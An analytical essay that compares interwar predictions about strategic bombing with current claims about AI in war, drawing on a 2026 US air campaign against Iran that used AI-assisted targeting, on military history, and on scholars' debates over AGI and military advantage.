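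One of Holman's examples is Frank Morison, who devoted three-quarters of a 1937 book to the air raids of the First World War and the rest to arguing that they only hinted at what was coming. Morison calculated that bombers flying at 250 miles an hour would reach London's suburbs 12 minutes after being sighted over Beachy Head, on the south coast. Within a couple of years, Beachy Head had a radar station. Morison was roughly right about the speed of bombers, but he did not foresee how much earlier the defenders would detect them.

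Holman thinks believers in the singularity, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extrapolate as wildly from computer speeds and lifespans as the interwar forecasters did from bombing, and he gives them the same chance of being right. The comparison is a good reason to ask what a forecast leaves out. It cannot show that a particular forecast about AI is wrong, because some trends continue and a similar argument can reach a true conclusion.

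### The air war on Iran

On the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, President Trump said it would prevent Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon and destroy its missiles and missile industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). A briefing the Service issued the next day (2026) also quotes his promises "to annihilate their navy" and to stop Iran's allies from destabilising the region. Just Security points out that statements by American and Israeli leaders suggested they also hoped to bring down the regime, and that the emphasis later moved to reopening the Strait of Hormuz.

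The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer. In the first 24 hours of the 1991 war against Iraq, the figure was a little over 150. On the opening night, an air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This was the kind of quick blow against a leadership that O'Hanlon feared AI would make tempting, but Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him and the regime survived. Iran fired missiles and drones across the region and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil consumption before the war.

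The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April. On 5 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that "Operation Epic Fury is concluded" and had achieved its objectives, in remarks quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Says Offensive Phase of Iran War Over as Ship Hit* (2026). In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the conflict. The memorandum collapsed within weeks, and by September they were again trading limited strikes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026).

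The war had still not ended in early December. Bickerton (2026), in *US F-16 crashes near Iran*, reported that talks were at an impasse over Iran's enriched uranium and that Iran had repeatedly attacked shipping in the past month. A US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, reported the US military's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted the F-16 by mistake.

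American forces gained almost complete control of the air over Iran, which the Allies did not achieve over Germany until 1944. According to Just Security, they substantially damaged Iran's forces, but by August this had neither toppled the regime nor reopened the strait, and nobody could verify where much of the enriched uranium was. One explanation is that the attackers hit the most valuable targets first, so after Khamenei's death they had less left to threaten, and Iran's leaders had reason to think they were fighting for survival.

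Iran also adapted, much as the Germans had after Schweinfurt. It relied on mines, small boats and shore-launched missiles, which are cheap and easy to scatter. Even a modest number can keep merchant ships away, because shipowners respond to the risk of an attack. Bombers can reduce that risk, but they would have to find almost every weapon to remove it.

### Three minutes a target

The campaign used AI-assisted targeting, in which software sorts intelligence and proposes targets that people then approve. The American platform is the Maven Smart System. Arquilla says Maven is meant to combine nine kinds of sensor data, including video, radar and signals intelligence, with older databases. The aim is to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to attacking it.

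Arquilla argues that this speed leaves people too little time to judge. He puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, which allows just under three minutes for each. He also says an Air Force initiative called Dragon aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would allow 3.6 seconds for each.

The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026), in *The US Does Not Understand Air Power, Does Ukraine?*, gives a total of 13,500 targets by the April ceasefire, or roughly 340 a day over about 40 days. The two figures are compatible if the pace slowed after the first weeks.

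The division is correct, but it assumes that the military reviews targets one at a time, around the clock, and does no work beforehand. Many teams can work at once. The last column below is based on fifty teams, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Rate of attack | Time per target, one at a time | Time per target, fifty teams |
|---|---|---|
| 340 a day | 4 min 14 s | 3 h 32 min |
| 500 a day | 2 min 53 s | 2 h 24 min |
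| 1,000 a day | 1 min 26 s | 1 h 12 min |
| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 s | 3 min |

Planners can also study fixed sites, such as bases and factories, for months before a war, so Arquilla's figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. Preparation helps much less with a mobile launcher that appears and has to be hit within minutes. His worry is more convincing for the goal of 1,000 targets an hour, since even fifty teams would have only three minutes per target.

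### The school strike

Arquilla writes that a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school killed 150 people, 120 of them children, on the first day of the war. The school stands next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Arquilla attributes the strike to AI that used data from before the school opened a decade ago. People still had to approve the attack, but he writes that nobody checked the old data against recent satellite images. He does not name an inquiry that established this.

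If Arquilla's account is right, the data were out of date, the software relied on them, and the people in charge did not check. Only the software's part is specific to AI, since an analyst working by hand from the same records could have chosen the same building. He blames the Air Force's obsession with speed, but that explanation is weaker for the first day of a war than for any later day, because the attackers chose when to begin and could prepare their first targets. Speed may explain more about the following weeks, when he says air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and 10 hospitals.

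Arquilla also believes that people with the final say tend to defer to the software, and he cites Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets. That is plausible, but he gives no data on how often officers rejected a recommendation. In 1941 British crews often missed a correctly chosen target by miles, whereas a modern weapon can land exactly where its crew intended and still kill children because the database is wrong.

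### Was air power weak or misused?

The campaign's defenders judge it mainly by the damage it did. In the war's first days, the House Republican Policy Committee's *Background on Iran and Operation Epic Fury* listed the deaths of Khamenei and scores of other senior officials and a significant reduction in Iran's capabilities. Other supporters in Congress argued that Iran had been rebuilding its nuclear and missile programmes since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. On this view, weakening Iran is worthwhile even if its government survives. Critics can reply that the strait was open when the bombing began.

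Accounts also differ on how much weaker Iran became. Trump said that 18 or 19 per cent of its missile capability remained. In *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, the pseudonymous military writer Secretary of Defense Rock (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report on a leaked confidential CIA assessment that Iran had kept about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles. In October, the Congressional Research Service still found that reports varied.

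O'Brien is as harsh about the results as Arquilla, writing that the bombing achieved nothing strategic and arguably left Iran stronger. But he blames the way the United States used its air power, because he thinks neither the White House nor the Pentagon understands what aircraft can do and what they will struggle to do. He adds that AI targeting fell far short of expectations. Neither he nor Arquilla can compare the campaign with one fought without AI. Their evidence is that the strategy failed even with AI, which leaves open whether AI made individual strikes better or worse.

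Just Security's account of the opening days lends some support to O'Brien's diagnosis. In that account, the attacks threw Iran's leadership into disorder, but the United States had no further operation ready to exploit it. Faster targeting could not have made up for that, and might even have used up the best targets sooner.

Air power's advocates defended the wartime bombing in much the same way. This defence can excuse any failure unless its supporters say in advance what proper use would look like. O'Brien does offer a comparison with Ukraine's long-range campaign against Russia, including its drone attacks on the warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries. He thinks the Ukrainians show signs of understanding air power better than the Americans do, but he calls their campaign uneven and believes a more methodical one might have achieved more.

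## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The argument from bombers to AI has four premises:

1. Advocates overrate weapons that no major war has tested.
2. Enemies adapt, so an early advantage fades.
3. Military superiority does not ensure political success.
4. AI resembles the bomber closely enough for the bombing record to apply.

If all four premises hold, a government should not expect AI to be decisive in the strong sense. Only the last is about the bomber. Herbert Lin, a physicist who studies security and technology at Stanford, and Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, defend parts of the other three without relying on interwar bombing. Lin argues mainly from American weapons programmes since 1945, and Weisiger from the fighting in Ukraine and other wars.

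### Untested weapons

Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, lists weapons that delivered far less than their backers promised. In 1966 the secretary of the US Army said engineers had solved all the major problems of shooting down ballistic missiles. The one site that came into service opened in 1975 and closed within months. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires shells by electromagnetism instead of explosive. The Navy gave up in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out too quickly.

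Lin gives psychological, organisational and cultural causes for this optimism, and some of them fit the interwar airmen well. One is motivated reasoning, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome evidence. Douhet did this when he dismissed the air raids of the First World War as uninformative but kept the story of the panic at Brescia. Lin also describes a habit of judging only from the evidence at hand, as when a briefing on missile defence covers the successful tests and omits the decoys that nobody has tried. Henry Arnold made a similar mistake when he judged the bomber from manoeuvres against the fighters of the day.

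The comparison also holds for organisational causes. Lin argues that military services compete hardest for money and missions in peacetime, and the airmen wanted a service of their own. He adds that outsiders can seldom tell deliberate overselling from sincere belief. It is clearer that the airmen concealed their plans for the bomber than that they concealed doubts about its power.

Lin's cultural causes fit the interwar airmen less well. He points to the American military's "can-do" ethos and its memory of radar and the atomic bomb, but both inventions came too late to influence anyone in the 1920s. The ethos cannot explain why John Pershing, who served in the same army, disagreed with the airmen, or why an Italian and a Briton agreed with them. Lin also draws on scholars who argue that each service favours innovations that suit its idea of real war, and their argument explains the airmen's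 views better.

We can know why people overrate weapons without knowing how often they do. Lin's main examples are nearly all disappointments, and a different selection would give a different impression. Aircraft carriers were also largely untested between the wars, yet in 1942 American and Japanese fleets fought whole battles using carrier aircraft, without their ships ever sighting each other. Henry Tizard, who had doubted the value of bombing Germany on a large scale, ranked aircraft among the three great influences on twentieth-century naval warfare (Ding and Dafoe 2021, *Engines of Power*). The officers who believed carriers would transform war at sea were right, but carriers did not bring quick victory. Japan opened its war against the United States with a very successful carrier raid on Pearl Harbor and surrendered less than four years later.

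Lin himself thinks people can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. He cites the futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In 1977 government auditors criticised GPS because its users had not formally established a need for it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms in 1991, but American forces now depend on GPS so heavily that they worry about losing it. The bomber fits the law too. Douhet badly overestimated what bombers could do in 1940, but by the 1950s a single aircraft could destroy a city with a nuclear weapon, which was more destruction than he had predicted from ten. Because the law does not define when the short run ends and the long run begins, both sceptics and enthusiasts about AI can cite it.

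The case against quick victory cannot depend on AI being weak, because Lin describes successes as well as failures. One experimental system, trained on pictures of a single missile seen at an angle, worked about 25 per cent of the time on groups of missiles seen from above, but gave 90 per cent confidence to its wrong answers. Marines evaded another by hiding under cardboard boxes and turning somersaults. Both were narrow recognition systems, however, and Lin's successes include software that monitors more than 3,000 aircraft for parts about to fail.

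Newer models can do much more. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, one for digital signatures and one for encryption. Neither attack affected systems in use. The same model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. American forces used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to rank targets and plan strikes in Iran. Unlike the airmen, AI developers have often been right about what their machines could do. The remaining doubt is whether such capabilities can win a war.

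### Enemies adapt

In 1969 Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, described what he called the fallacy of the last move, the mistake of expecting a new weapon to give a lasting advantage without accounting for the enemy's response. The engineer Attal's objection to Douhet, about shells and armour, was much the same.

Lin illustrates the fallacy with missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States deployed them in the early 1970s, and its leaders assumed that nobody would match American skill at miniaturisation for a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own, and because its missiles were larger, each could carry more warheads.

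The result left both countries less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy the other side's force, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 200, a fifth of its force, which gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

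The Soviets copied the new weapon, while the British had stopped the bomber with radar and fighters. Cheap responses can also work. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that both sides in Ukraine use jamming and simple netting against drones.

AI might change this pattern by speeding up the response to each countermeasure. Britain had nearly twenty years between Douhet's first edition and the summer of 1940, whereas programmers can revise software in weeks or less. A force that always adapts first can stay ahead without ever finding a move its enemy can't counter. The bombing record doesn't rule this out, because no air force of the 1940s could redesign its bombers between raids. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, expects a "battlefield singularity", the point at which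 war moves too fast for people to keep up (*Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War*, CNAS, 2025). But speed does not guarantee control, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compares the danger to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another faster than anyone can intervene.

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre argues that AI and drones are "now transforming warfare" and that the United States will not have an advantage in either. He doubts it can keep a lead in AI long enough to matter, because Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months and commercial AI spreads faster than armed forces can absorb it. He thinks it matters more who learns to use the technology first. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the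 Royal Air Force in charge of naval aviation. Scharre's position shows that someone can expect AI to change war profoundly and still reject predictions of an easy victory.

A lead of a few months could still be enough if a country could win before the lead ran out. A cyberattack might take hours, but a ground war takes much longer. Weisiger argues that both sides in a ground war would destroy each other's drones and other equipment so quickly that factory output would limit what even the best AI could achieve.

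Cost also limits defence against drones. By Scharre's figures, a Patriot missile costs about $4 million and the Iranian Shahed drone it shoots down about $35,000, a ratio of 114 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Merops, a newer interceptor, costs about $15,000, less than half as much as the Shahed. But some estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000, which would make it cheaper than Merops.

Defenders will also use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an August letter in which technology companies predicted more frequent and more complicated AI cyberattacks, but also said AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses. Defenders may be unable to install the fixes in time, and a military would be unwise to assume otherwise.

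### Turning superiority into success

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Weisiger argues that even AGI would give the first country to use it a smaller advantage than many people expect.

Weisiger also argues that intelligence has limits, because a capable enemy avoids being predictable and even a perfect strategist will therefore sometimes lose. In the simplest case, rock-paper-scissors, a genius playing against someone who chooses each move at random with equal probability wins a third of the games, the same as anyone else. War offers more room for skill, and real commanders are not perfectly random, but Weisiger's point about risk still holds. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on the French and British failing to notice the main attack in time to cut it off. An AGI might have identified this plan as the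 best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

Nuclear weapons set another limit. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of an enemy's weapons, because even one that got through could do intolerable damage. The political scientist James Fearon agrees in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He adds that nobody could test such an attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random.

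Even a complete battlefield victory may not produce the political result the victor wants. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it preferred. He doubts that AI propaganda would help much, because people who suspected it might resist harder.

Some wars have also achieved their political aims. In 1991, after an air campaign, a ground offensive drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 100 hours. The Allies remade the governments of Germany and Japan after 1945, but only after years of war and with armies of occupation. Force works better for expelling an army than for making a population accept a new government. If AI does make quick victories possible, they are more likely to be victories that expel an army.

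Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, worries more about a sudden breakthrough. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company could create the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent in the field. He warned that AGI might bring a "significant first-mover advantage via the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Mitre said only that this might happen, so he could be right about the worst case and Weisiger about the likely one. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* is harder to reconcile with Weisiger, because it predicts that whoever leads in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will have a decisive military advantage".

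Weisiger accepts that AGI would be most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in cyberattack. He still expects limited damage, because precautions against human hackers would hinder an AGI too. His example is the air gap, keeping a computer off every outside network. Air gaps sometimes fail because people carry files across them. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, probably crossed an air gap on a USB drive.

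A discovery in 2026 casts more serious doubt on his reasoning. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming alone will not remove them. People trusted this cryptography largely because human experts had tried to break it and failed. A defence can therefore survive human attack for years and still have flaws that AI will help to expose.

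The findings do not show that AI could leave a country defenceless. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how much damage an attacker could have done.

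The danger would have been greater if a hostile government had made the discovery and kept it secret. Everyone can see a bomber, but people have no reason to replace a code they still trust. In the First World War the British broke German ciphers and tracked German communications at sea, which Ding and Dafoe cite as a major reason for the defeat of the U-boats. This is an exception to the rule that enemies adapt, although Britain did not win until 1918.

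Expectations about a weapon can be dangerous even if they are wrong. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that a government might attack a rival it believes is close to acquiring a disarming weapon, whether or not the weapon would work. O'Hanlon fears that AI will make leaders too confident of winning, but AI could also make them afraid to wait while a rival develops such a weapon.

### A bomber or electricity?

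The comparison with the bomber is closest for AI-assisted targeting, which is meant to solve a problem that limited strategic bombing from the start. The comparison is much weaker for AI as a whole. Ding and Dafoe argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has a wide range of uses, and becomes more valuable as people develop other technologies to go with it. Aircraft kept improving and worked well with other technologies, but Ding and Dafoe think aircraft had too few uses to qualify. Some scholars count aircraft as general-purpose, and Ding and Dafoe accept that the boundary is fuzzy.

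Manufacturers had dynamos in the 1870s, but replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor achieved little. The main gains in factory productivity came only in the 1920s, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work around them.

Armed forces adopted electricity gradually too, in searchlights, telephones, radio and equipment for aiming guns. Few of these were weapons in themselves. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Lin cites, has pointed out that electricity's main military value did not come from electrocuting enemy troops. Electricity was a general-purpose technology, and one of its later uses, radar, helped to defeat the bombers that Douhet thought unstoppable.

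If AI follows the same course, its military effects will come from many improvements in intelligence, supply, communications and manufacturing, which Ding and Dafoe expect to matter more than AI weapons. They suggest that the process, which began with advances in machine learning in the early 2010s, could last until around the 2050s. A sudden victory through AI would then be unlikely, but AI would matter more in the long run than the bomber ever did. It is therefore a mistake to cite Douhet as a reason to dismiss AI altogether.

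The date now looks too late, at least for the first large effects. Ding and Dafoe wrote in 2021, before armed forces had large language models. Scharre reports that the Pentagon has since offered such models to three million military and civilian staff, and that more than a million have used them. Many of these users may be at the stage of the factory owner who had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but not yet rearranged the machines. Unlike electricity, though, AI can help with the rearranging, by writing software and planning new ways to work. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one historical case cannot establish a general rule and that adoption may be getting faster.

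Ding and Dafoe also disagree with Scharre about who will benefit. Scharre thinks cheap drones and widely available AI help weaker countries catch up. Ding and Dafoe think a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They compare Britain and Russia before 1914. Russia had submarines nearly as good as Britain's, but it lacked electrical firms and trained staff. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. The Germans won the battle and took about 100,000 prisoners.

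Both views can be partly right. A small country can buy or copy a drone much more easily than build data centres and train thousands of engineers, so Scharre's prediction seems safer for a war fought mainly with cheap drones. Ding and Dafoe's argument applies better to a long contest between industrial powers, where an advantage in AI could be large and lasting without producing a quick victory.
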